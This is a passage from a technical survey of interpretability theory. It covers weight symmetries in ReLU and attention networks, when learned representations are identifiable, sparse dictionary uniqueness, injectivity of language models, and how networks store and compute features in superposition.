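In general, the second layer hides a boundary if one first-layer neuron has a positive weight to every second-layer neuron, while all the other weights and biases of the second layer are negative. Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that the boundary can turn, as in the last formula, only if the second layer has one neuron, and that with two or more it can only shift.

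For generic weights in a bottleneck network with at least two first-layer neurons, the function determines the weights up to order and scale. The only exceptions are networks in which some second-layer neuron has only negative or only positive weights and bias, or in which the second layer hides a boundary. One can check whether a network is unique in this sense from the signs in its second layer alone. If a first-layer boundary is not hidden, meaning that it contains a point where some second-layer neuron is on, then every generic network in the same fiber has that boundary too. This is an important step in the proof.

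The theorem describes each fiber by explicit equations and inequalities, so it also provides an equivalence test. An algorithm can decide whether two generic weight settings of the same bottleneck architecture compute the same function, in time polynomial in the size of the network. Testing the two networks on inputs could not prove that they are equivalent, however many outputs matched.

The exceptions depend on conditions on signs, which still hold after small changes to the weights, so they make up a nonzero share of all weight settings. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give bounds for weights chosen uniformly from a ball around zero. Between 75% and 88% of settings are unique up to order and scale when each hidden layer has four neurons, and this rises to between 99.0% and 99.5% when each has ten. These figures do not measure how often training produces an exception, since trained weights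 do not have random signs.

### Layers that are unique only in pairs

A ReLU network is identifiable if its function determines its weights up to the order and scale of its neurons. Checking each pair of consecutive layers is not enough to establish that the whole network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that there are networks with three hidden layers that are not identifiable, even though the first and second layers together are, and so are the second and third.

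A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first layer has the outputs u₁ and u₂, and the next two layers compute

y₁ = σ(u₁ − u₂ − 1),  y₂ = σ(2u₁ − u₂ + 1),  z = σ(y₂ − y₁ + 1)

Since u₁ is never negative, y₂ is never smaller than y₁, and the last neuron is always on. Its bias can shift as long as the output bias compensates. But anyone who studied the last two layers separately, with arbitrary inputs, would find that the neuron can switch off. For instance, u₁ = −5 and u₂ = −10 give y₁ = 4 and y₂ = 1. The signs of the weights in either pair of layers do not reveal that the neuron is always on in the full network. An account of a deep network assembled from separate studies of neighbouring layers may therefore include thresholds that have no effect in the full network.

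Networks with polynomial activation functions are simpler in this respect. If σ(z) = zʳ, it is possible to establish identifiability from pairs of layers, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite recent proofs that generic weights are unique up to order and scale, depending on the degree r. The degree matters because squares mix easily:

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

By contrast, x₁³ + x₂³ is a sum of two cubes of linear expressions in only one way.

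### Attention

Attention heads allow much more freedom. As explained in the first section, the score between positions t and s depends on the dot product of Q hₜ and K hₛ, two vectors of length k. Take any invertible k × k matrix M, and replace Q by MQ and K by (M⁻¹)ᵀK, where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns. Then

(MQ hₜ) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀK hₛ) = hₜᵀ QᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀK hₛ = (Q hₜ) · (K hₛ)

so every score stays the same. Similarly, we can replace V by NV and O by ON⁻¹ for any invertible N, because the output contains only the product of O and V. What a head does therefore depends only on QᵀK, which determines where it attends, and OV, which determines what it moves. The heads of a layer can also trade places.

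Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that an attention layer has no other symmetries, provided that each head's QᵀK and OV have the highest rank their sizes allow and no two heads have the same QᵀK. The main step is to show that the outputs of heads with different QᵀK cannot sum to zero on every input unless OV is zero for each of those heads.

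Researchers can therefore describe a head by its two products without making any arbitrary choice. But a claim about the fifth coordinate of its query vectors (the vectors Q hₜ) depends on which of many equivalent heads training produced. So do claims about distances and angles between query vectors, since M can stretch the space. A sparse autoencoder trained on query vectors minimises a squared distance, so its dictionary can also depend on M.

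Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, restricts M. It divides the query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. This puts a rotation between Q and K in the score that depends on the distance from t to s, and M cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that only matrices that rotate and scale each pair separately do this. For vectors of length 64, this reduces the free numbers in M from 4,096 to 64. The architecture fixes each pair's speed of rotation, so each pair has a distinct role, but the two axes within a pair are still arbitrary. N remains unrestricted. An older method, which adds a sinusoidal position vector to each input vector, restricts neither M nor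 N.

The final softmax creates another symmetry. It turns a score for each possible next token into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix changes every score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

### When single coordinates are meaningful

A set of activations has a preferred basis (or "privileged basis") if the architecture gives its individual axes a special role. The feed-forward neurons of a transformer have one, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, σ turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, we get about (1.41, 0), which σ does not change. No fixed matrix applied after σ can correct for this difference on all inputs, although one can correct for reordering and positive rescaling. The preferred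 basis makes single neurons a sensible place to look for features, but it does not imply that each neuron represents only one.

The residual stream has no operation of this kind. Every part of the transformer reads from the stream and adds to it through matrices. Ignoring layer normalisation for now, we can left-multiply by any invertible matrix R both the starting vectors and everything that later parts add, and right-multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by R⁻¹. Each stream vector h becomes Rh, and the output stays the same. All blocks must use the same R because each block adds to what is already in the stream.

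Layer normalisation limits the choice of R. One common version, RMSNorm, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length. R must then be a rotation or reflection, up to a common scale factor. The original version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction of the vector whose entries are all 1, so van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts only the rotations that leave this vector fixed. In both versions, we first have to merge the learned scale factors into the matrices that follow the normalisation.

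GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 dimensions in its residual stream. The permitted rotations have 293,761 free parameters, and the matrices M and N of its 144 heads have another 1,179,648. Van Nierop calculates the total as 1,473,409, or about 1.3% of the model's weights. This is still enough to make the stream's coordinates arbitrary, because one coordinate of GPT-2 can be a mixture of all 768 in an equivalent model. There may be further symmetries, since Tran and colleagues knew of no complete classification for deep models when they wrote their 2026 paper.

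Methods for studying the residual stream should therefore not depend on the choice of axes. A list of the largest coordinates of h changes with the axes. Sparse autoencoders meet the requirement for rotations, because rotating the activations and the dictionary together preserves all lengths and so leaves the training objective unchanged.

The training algorithm can still favour particular axes where the architecture does not. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its path depends on the coordinate system. The random starting weights can also affect which member of a fiber training reaches. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) illustrate this in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* for an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Their example is the linear network f(x) = UVᵀx with 2 × 2 matrices U and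 V, which has four independent continuous symmetries. Three quantities stay constant throughout training, including the squared length of the first column of U minus that of the first column of V. The starting weights therefore determine the balance between the two matrices at the end of training, whatever the task.

### Agreement on the data only

All these classifications concern networks that agree on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Zhao and colleagues distinguish exact symmetries, which preserve the output on all inputs, from data-dependent ones, which preserve it only on a particular set. The two XOR networks in the first section agree when the inputs are bits but not on all real inputs, so no exact symmetry connects them.

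Data-dependent symmetries can be far larger. If we only want to preserve the output for a single input x, we can change the first layer almost at will and then adjust the output weights, which only have to map one list of activations to the original output. The same method works for several inputs as long as their lists of activations remain linearly independent, which is possible for up to n inputs if the hidden layer has n neurons. But preserving the function on all inputs would generically determine the input weights up to order and scale.

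Training may not determine even the function that a network computes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on dot products between its outputs for pairs of inputs, so rotating all the outputs changes the function but not the loss.

A language model receives only sequences of tokens, so the vectors that reach its layers are a tiny part of those covered by the theorems. If no text activates a particular feed-forward neuron, changing its output weights does not affect the model's behaviour, but it counts as changing the function under the theorems. The exact symmetries therefore give only a lower bound on the range of networks that behave identically in use.

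## Theorems on when internal representations are unique

Researchers mostly describe a network through its activations, so the many weight settings in a fiber would matter little if they all produced essentially the same activations. Reordering and rescaling neurons only reorders and rescales the activations. But reversing neurons changes which inputs switch them on, so a network's function does not always determine its activations, even up to order and scale. How much the function determines depends on the layer, the number of outputs and which differences between activations are ignored.

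### Hidden factors behind the data

A model can describe images accurately without representing the independent factors that vary among them, such as an object's size and brightness. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this is possible when the factors can combine nonlinearly, because there are infinitely many ways to transform the data into independent variables.

For example, let u₁ be an object's rank in size and u₂ its rank in brightness, independent and both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each rank into a normally distributed number, z = Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Because the two normal numbers are independent, they form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees and converting back with Φ gives new coordinates that are again independent and evenly spread,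 but each one mixes size and brightness. An object of median size that is brighter than 84% of the others, (0.5, 0.84), moves to about (0.24, 0.76). A model that uses the new coordinates can generate the same images with the same frequencies, so no amount of data favours the original factors.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of two or more independent factors, there are other coordinates that mix the factors together but produce the same distribution of data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to identify, without labels, the models whose coordinates matched the true factors.

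These theorems apply when there are no further assumptions. If the factors combine linearly and are not normally distributed, for instance, standard methods can recover them. Observing a second variable along with each input, such as a label, can also make recovery possible. Classifiers and language models have such a variable in the label or next token they learn to predict.

### Equal predictions and the final layer

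Such a model turns an input x into a final vector f(x) of length m, and its last matrix contains a vector g(y) for each possible output y. Its predictions are

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form make equal predictions and their outputs are varied enough, an invertible linear map connects their final vectors.

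The proof takes a few lines. Call the two models (f, g) and (f*, g*), and compare each output y with a fixed output y₀. In the ratio of their probabilities the sum cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f*(x) · (g*(y) − g*(y₀))

Now choose m different outputs y. Collect the m differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and the differences for the other model as the columns of L*. Then

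Lᵀ f(x) = L*ᵀ f*(x)

and if both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = A f*(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L*ᵀ

The matrix A is the same for every input. L can be invertible only if there are at least m + 1 outputs and the vectors g(y) vary in all m dimensions. Language models easily have enough outputs. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The proof doesn't depend on how the models compute f, so they can differ in architecture and depth.

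Because A can be any invertible matrix, the predictions do not determine lengths or angles. Suppose two texts have the final vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. An equivalent model can represent them as (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), less than 6 degrees apart, and adjust g to compensate. Researchers who measure how similar two texts are by the angle between their vectors are therefore measuring something that the predictions do not determine. Most transformers have a final normalisation layer, which narrows the choice of A. Changing A does not affect whether a flat boundary separates two groups of texts.

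*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumptions that the outputs are varied enough and that both models have the same m. If the differences between the vectors g(y) don't span the whole space, the model's representation can contain anything in the remaining directions, even a nonlinear function of the input, without affecting its predictions. The representations of equivalent models are then linearly related only after projecting out the parts that don't affect the output.

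Marconato and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". If the conditions hold, a researcher who finds this property in one model can conclude that every model with the same predictions has it. The theorem does not explain why trained models have such properties.

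### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained models hardly ever make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions are enough. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over inputs of

Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p*(y | x) )

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their final vectors. A small version of the construction has four labels and two dimensions. All inputs with the same label share a final vector f, and the label's output vector is ρf, where ρ is a positive number.

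| Label | Final vector in model 1 | Final vector in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| ship | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| truck | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

With ρ = 10, both models give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence is about 0.0005 and approaches zero as ρ grows. But no linear map turns one column into the other, because a linear map that leaves "cat" at (0, 1) must also leave "ship" at (0, −1). The models disagree only about very unlikely labels. For a picture of a cat, model 1 gives "dog" a chance of about 1 in 22,000 and "ship" about 1 in 485 million, and model 2 swaps these two probabilities.

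In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none, stayed at or below 0.001. They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors and found a pair with almost the same test loss but a correlation of only 0.55. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. This pair is weaker evidence than the theorem, because its KL divergence was not small (about 1.1) and ten classes have little room in two dimensions.

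A different measure of closeness, the logit distance, does guarantee a linear match. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared the models' logits, the scores f(x) · g(y) before the softmax, shifted to average zero for each input. The logit distance is the root mean squared distance between the two models' logit vectors. If it is small compared with how much the logits vary in their least variable direction, the canonical correlation must be close to 1. In the example with four labels, the logit distance is ρ√2, so it grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

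If no probability falls below some number τ, a small KL divergence also implies a small logit distance, but the guarantee is very weak. The squared logit distance can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

The choice of measure matters in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise birds, and a linear classifier could also recover attributes such as crest colour from its final vectors. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence matched or beat the teacher at naming the birds, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their vectors only slightly better than chance. Students trained to match the logits kept much more of this information. A linear feature found in a teacher may therefore be missing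 from a student that predicts just as well.

### Earlier layers

The proof of linear identifiability depends on the dot product f(x) · g(y), which appears only at the end of the network. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues described proving similar results for earlier layers as an open problem. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' final layers matched each other linearly much better than three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the four models differ in width and make different predictions.

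Stronger results exist for networks with the polynomial activation function σ(z) = zʳ. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi et al., 2025) gives conditions under which, for generic weights, only finitely many sets of activations in each hidden layer are compatible with the network's function, up to reordering and rescaling neurons. For networks without biases, r = 2 is enough if the layers never widen and there are at least two outputs. If the layer widths go from 10 to 50 and back to 10, the paper's criterion requires r to be at least 10. No such result can hold for almost all weights in ReLU networks, because a hidden neuron's boundary can shift continuously without changing the network's function.

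A wide hidden layer can also contain activations that have no net effect on the output. In the first XOR network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations, (1, 0). Suppose we add two copies of the neuron σ(10x₁ − 10x₂), with output weights 1 and −1. Their contributions to the output cancel on every input, so the function stays the same. But the hidden activations are now (1, 0, 0, 0) for (0, 1) and (1, 0, 10, 10) for (1, 0), and the angle between them is 86 degrees.

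In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of parameter symmetries affects the activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by undoing these steps. To compare two networks, they computed the dot product of each network's activation vectors for every pair of test inputs, then correlated the results from the two networks. Neuroscientists use much the same method to compare networks with brain recordings.

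Among ReLU networks that compute the same function, the range of possible correlations with a fixed set of reference data grows with the width of the layer until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most the input dimension plus one, this limit is generically the full range from −1 to 1. With 100 test images, 4,949 more neurons than the function needs are enough to reach the limit. A high correlation with brain data is therefore weak evidence that a network computes what the brain does, unless there is a separate reason to rule out such extra neurons.

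Theiss and colleagues found one possible reason. Their theorem concerns the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights among equivalent networks. If the layer is wide enough and the features meet a linear independence condition, these networks all have the same dot products between activations. They contain no neurons that cancel each other, and each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Many training procedures penalise squared weights, which pushes networks towards this minimum, but the theorem assumes that they reach it exactly.

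### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Linear identifiability leaves the axes of the final layer undetermined, but sparsity might determine them. Suppose every activation vector is h = Dz, a weighted sum of at most k columns of an unknown dictionary D, with the weights given by the nonzero entries of z. An equivalent model with activations Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, has the dictionary AD and the same z. So if z is unique up to the order and scale of its entries, the features do not depend on A.

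Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein gave conditions for this in 2006. Any 2k columns of D must be linearly independent, so that no vector has two different representations with at most k columns. The data must also include at least k + 1 examples of every combination of k columns, with no accidental linear dependencies among them. All vectors that use the same k columns lie in a k-dimensional subspace. A set of k + 1 vectors that use different combinations normally does not, so these subspaces can be identified from the data. Each column of D then spans the line where several of the subspaces meet.

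Features are easiest to identify when each vector uses only one of them (k = 1), because the vectors then lie along separate lines, one per feature. In the plane, uniqueness already fails at k = 2, because any two non-parallel directions can be combined to produce every vector.

The independence condition is easy to meet when activations have hundreds of dimensions and each uses a few dozen columns. The condition on the data is much harder to meet, because a dictionary of 16,384 columns with 32 in use at a time has more than 10⁹⁹ combinations, and no dataset can include them all. Other theorems require far fewer examples but assume that features occur roughly at random.

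Features in language are unlikely to occur at random. Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and another for "dog", and that "dog" never occurs without "animal". Another dictionary could replace the "dog" direction with the sum of the two. It would reconstruct every activation equally well and represent a dog with one nonzero entry instead of two, so a penalty on nonzero entries would favour it, even if the network uses the original directions separately.

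Sparse autoencoders depart from the theorem in other ways. They reconstruct activations only approximately, so equivalent models can get different dictionaries, as with query vectors. Their encoder is a single layer, which may not be able to compute the sparsest z even for the right dictionary. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations are sums of a few fixed directions, either. The uniqueness theorems therefore do not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder finds the network's own features, and dictionaries trained from different random seeds differ in practice.

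### Different prompts, different activations

A separate question is whether activations determine the input, and for language models they almost always do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proves that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, a transformer maps different prompts to different activations at the final token.

The squared distance between two different prompts' activations is a function of the network's weights. If every operation in the network is analytic (equal to a power series near each point), then so is this function, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the sets of weights that make the distance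 zero for some pair still have no volume when combined. Random starting weights therefore almost surely give different prompts different activations, and this almost surely remains true after any finite number of training steps. The proof covers GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, but not ReLU itself, which is not analytic at zero.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, a vector of 768 numbers can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values, while GPT-2 has about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² possible prompts of 1,024 tokens, so some prompts must produce the same vector. Such collisions are evidently rare, because Nikolaou and colleagues found none in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also gave an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time.

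Knowing that the activations contain the whole prompt is little help in working out what the network uses. In XOR, for example, the two input bits already determine the answer. The hidden layer adds no information, but it puts the answer in a form that the next layer can extract with one matrix. To describe a computation, researchers need to know which information the later layers can extract, and injectivity does not determine that.

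### Matching any algorithm to any network

Injectivity also makes it easy for false descriptions of a network to pass a common test. To test whether a network runs a certain algorithm, researchers often look for a map that translates its activations into the algorithm's variables. They run the network on one input, replace the value of a variable with its value from another input, and translate back into activations. The description passes if the network's output always matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any function, almost any algorithm passes for almost any network that solves the task.

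The claim that a certain layer of a parity network stores the parity of the first half of the bits can pass every test even if the network never computes that parity. Because each input has its own activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, compute the parity itself and output it as a variable. When the researcher changes the variable, the reverse map can return whatever activations make the later layers produce the required output.

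The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, which leaves almost all of the activation space free for altered states. It also assumes that different inputs have different activations in every layer, that each layer has activations leading to every possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. These assumptions are plausible for language models, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports the one about different activations. In an experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They fitted nonlinear maps to language models with random weights, and the maps achieved a perfect score for this algorithm even though the models could not do the task at all.

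The natural response is to restrict the maps, and most researchers already use linear ones. But linear maps miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to choose how complicated a map may be.

One option is to count the map as part of the description, so a map that does the algorithm's work makes the description longer. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a general criterion that would support this. It selects the least complex explanation that stays within a set error and is detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the network does, as well as the final output. However, they acknowledge that complexity depends on the reader, so two researchers could still prefer different descriptions.

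Using linear maps to read a model's representations is best justified at the final layer. If models make the same predictions and their outputs are varied enough, their final-layer representations differ only by a linear map. So if a linear map can read something from one model's final layer, another linear map can read it from any of the others. No comparable theorem covers the middle layers of a transformer, where researchers look for most circuits.

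## Theorems on holding and computing more features than neurons

How well a linear map can read one feature from a layer also depends on how many other features the layer holds. A space with d dimensions fits at most d perpendicular directions, so if a layer holds more than d features (superposition), some of their directions are not perpendicular. Reading one of these features also picks up a little of the others, an error called interference.

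### Nearly perpendicular directions

If directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof that uses random vectors. Take m vectors with d entries each, and choose every entry at random to be 1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length 1, and the dot product of two vectors, their overlap, is an average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays from zero:

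P(|overlap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²d/2)

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of vectors. Adding up the chances for all of them (a step known as a union bound) shows that the chance of an overlap of ε or more anywhere is less than m² exp(−ε²d/2). This is at most 1 as long as

m ≤ exp(ε²d/4)

so for any such m, at least one choice of signs keeps every overlap below ε. In 4,096 dimensions, about 28,000 directions fit if ε is 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if ε is 0.2, which still means angles of at least 78 degrees. The arrangement does not have to be special, either. With a tenth as many vectors, at least 99% of all random choices work.

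### How many features can be active at once

Suppose that each feature is either active or not, and that the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions. The dot product with one feature's direction is then 1 if that feature is active and 0 if it is not, plus its overlaps with the other active features. With k active features, these overlaps can add up to as much as k times the largest one. A threshold at ½ therefore separates active from inactive features if every overlap is below 1/(2k). For overlaps this small, the formula above guarantees the following numbers of directions in 4,096 dimensions.

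| Features active at once | Overlaps must stay below | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10¹¹¹ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 0.167 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 0.125 | 9 million |
| 5 | 0.1 | 28,000 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 1,200 |

With six active features, the guaranteed number of directions is already smaller than the 4,096 that can be exactly perpendicular. So the exponential number of directions is useful only if very few features are active at the same time.

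The table assumes the worst case, in which all overlaps are as large as possible and have the same sign. If the active features are a random selection, their overlaps partly cancel, and the interference is typically of order √(k/d), as *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes. With 41 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.1, so interference above ½ would be five standard deviations from the mean. With a million stored features, a threshold at ½ would therefore misclassify fewer than one per input on average. Real features do not occur at random, so how many a network can hold depends on whether features that tend to occur together also have overlapping directions.

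### Linear and nonlinear reading

Features can be read by methods other than dot products. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is active. The dot products are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features appear to be active. Another method is to find the strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ that reproduce the vector (0.6, 0.8) exactly with the smallest |z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃|. The strengths 0.6, 0.8 and 0 total 1.4, while 0, 0 and 1 total 1, so this method correctly finds that only the third feature is active.

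The method belongs to compressed sensing, a theory that Candès, Tao, Donoho and others developed in the mid-2000s. They showed that for suitable directions, random ones included, it recovers the strengths exactly whenever at most k of them are nonzero and d is at least a constant times

k log(m/k)

The directions have to be known in advance. Finding them from activations alone is harder, and is the unknown-dictionary problem discussed in the previous section.

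For linear reading, Garg and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions of order k² log m is enough and that

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

is necessary, again up to constants. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for compressed sensing but roughly quadruples them for linear reading. For this reason, Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a dot product can recover each feature. The first can be true without the second.

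Their proof of the lower bound starts from an m × m table whose entry (i, j) is the response of the probe for feature i (the vector that reads it) to the direction of feature j. Accurate reading requires diagonal entries close to 1. Let δ be the permitted error, and call an off-diagonal entry large if its size is above δ/k. No row can contain 2k large entries, because at least k of them would have the same sign, and activating those k features together would cause an error larger than δ. A theorem about graphs then guarantees a group of at least m/(4k + 1) features with no large entries between them. The table for this group is nearly an identity matrix, and Alon proved in 2003 that such a matrix must have a high rank. The rank cannot exceed d, because the directions and probes have d coordinates, so d must be at least that high.

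The bound still holds if each probe has a bias and a ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates the inputs with a feature from those without, a threshold on the linear reading does too. Compressed sensing works better because it determines all the feature strengths jointly, which a single layer with one neuron per feature cannot do.

The bound restricts the overlaps between probes and directions, but not those between one direction and another. For example, let "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read both features without error, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues extend this idea to many features by adding one long vector to every direction and a different one to every probe. All the directions are then almost parallel, yet every feature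 remains readable. This is impossible if all the directions and probes have lengths close to 1. A large overlap between two directions therefore doesn't show that the features interfere. The encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder can also correctly assign different vectors to the same feature, because the encoder reads the feature and the decoder writes it.

### Computing with shared neurons

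A layer has to compute with features as well as store them. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons takes only d₂ linear readings, so it cannot read each of an exponential number of features separately. Researchers studying what shared neurons can compute have mostly used the logical AND of two features as their test case. One neuron can compute the AND of one pair as σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but computing every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons.

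*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the ANDs of all pairs with far fewer neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

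Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to each neuron with a probability of 5%. A feature reaches about 500 neurons, two features share about 25, and three share one or two. If features A, B and C are active and D and E are not, the average readings are as follows.

| Pair | Output of the neurons connected to both | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, or 2 if the neuron is also connected to C | 1.05 |
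| A and D | 0, unless the neuron is also connected to B or C | 0.10 |
| D and E | 0, unless the neuron is also connected to two of A, B and C | 0.007 |

None of these averages depends on the total number of features m. Adding features only makes it more likely that some pair has a reading far from its average, and preventing this takes relatively few extra neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active features, a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the right answer.

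The result is asymptotic, though. For 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons. For a million features, (log m)⁸ is about 1.3 billion, far less than the 500 billion pairs.

If the input features are in superposition, every neuron also receives their interference. The theorem for this case gives a width of order √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same width. The abstract by Hänni and colleagues gives m^(2/3), which is larger and therefore the safer figure. For a million features, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring ε and logarithmic factors.

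These widths do not include the readout, which needs a separate vector for each pair. The construction defines these vectors with full access to the weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small networks trained on this task, treats the readout as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers. A later layer can use any modest selection of the 500 billion ANDs, but not all of them separately.

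Random weights also work. Suppose each neuron has no bias and its weights are 1 or −1 at random. Take the average output of the neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign, and subtract the average output of the rest. If only A is active, both averages are ½, so the difference is 0. If A and B are both active, the neurons in the first group receive 2 or −2 and output 1 on average, while the rest receive 0, so the difference is 1. Hänni and colleagues proved a general version of this for normally distributed weights.

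A linear probe can therefore find the AND of two features, A and B, in a layer that was not trained to compute it. It can also find their XOR, because XOR equals A + B − 2(A AND B). Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe for a feature is weak evidence that the network uses that feature.

### Removing errors between layers

In a deep network, small errors in one layer's readings enter the next layer and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore require each reading to be within ε of 0 or 1 on every input. A threshold that separates active from inactive cases is not enough, because a reading very close to it can end up on the wrong side after a tiny error. They justify the requirement partly with a claim that is wrong as stated, that for some linearly separable features, no single layer makes their AND linearly separable. Their example is the pair "x₁ > 0" and "x₂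 > 0" on a square around the origin, but one layer can compute x₁ − σ(x₁ − x₂), the smaller of the two numbers, which is positive exactly when both are.

Their solution is to place an error-correcting layer after each layer of ANDs. If few features are active, it reads each feature and writes it, with random signs, to about √d randomly chosen positions out of d. Without errors, every position would hold a whole number. The layer then rounds each position with a staircase function made of ReLUs, whose first step is

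3σ(x − 1/3) − 3σ(x − 2/3)

This gives 0 for any x up to 1/3 and 1 for any x from 2/3 upwards, so it removes errors smaller than 1/3. The layer's output has less interference than its input, but some remains because active features occasionally share a position.

Rounding works only if the error at each position stays below 1/3, which limits the number of features. A position receives about m/√d features, and each reading has an error of about 1/√d. With random signs, the total is roughly

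√(m/√d) / √d = √m / d^(3/4)

so m can be at most of order d^(3/2). Hänni and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, a network of width m^(2/3)s² can carry out a circuit with m gates per layer and any depth polynomial in m, provided that at most s gates are active in any layer. It may fail on a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. For 4,096 neurons and few active gates, d^(3/2) is about 262,000 gates per layer before constants and logarithmic factors.

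If language models correct errors in a similar way, small changes to their activations should have little effect on their outputs. Hänni and colleagues cite a finding of this effect in GPT-2 and consider it weak evidence of error correction.

### Why computing needs more neurons than storing

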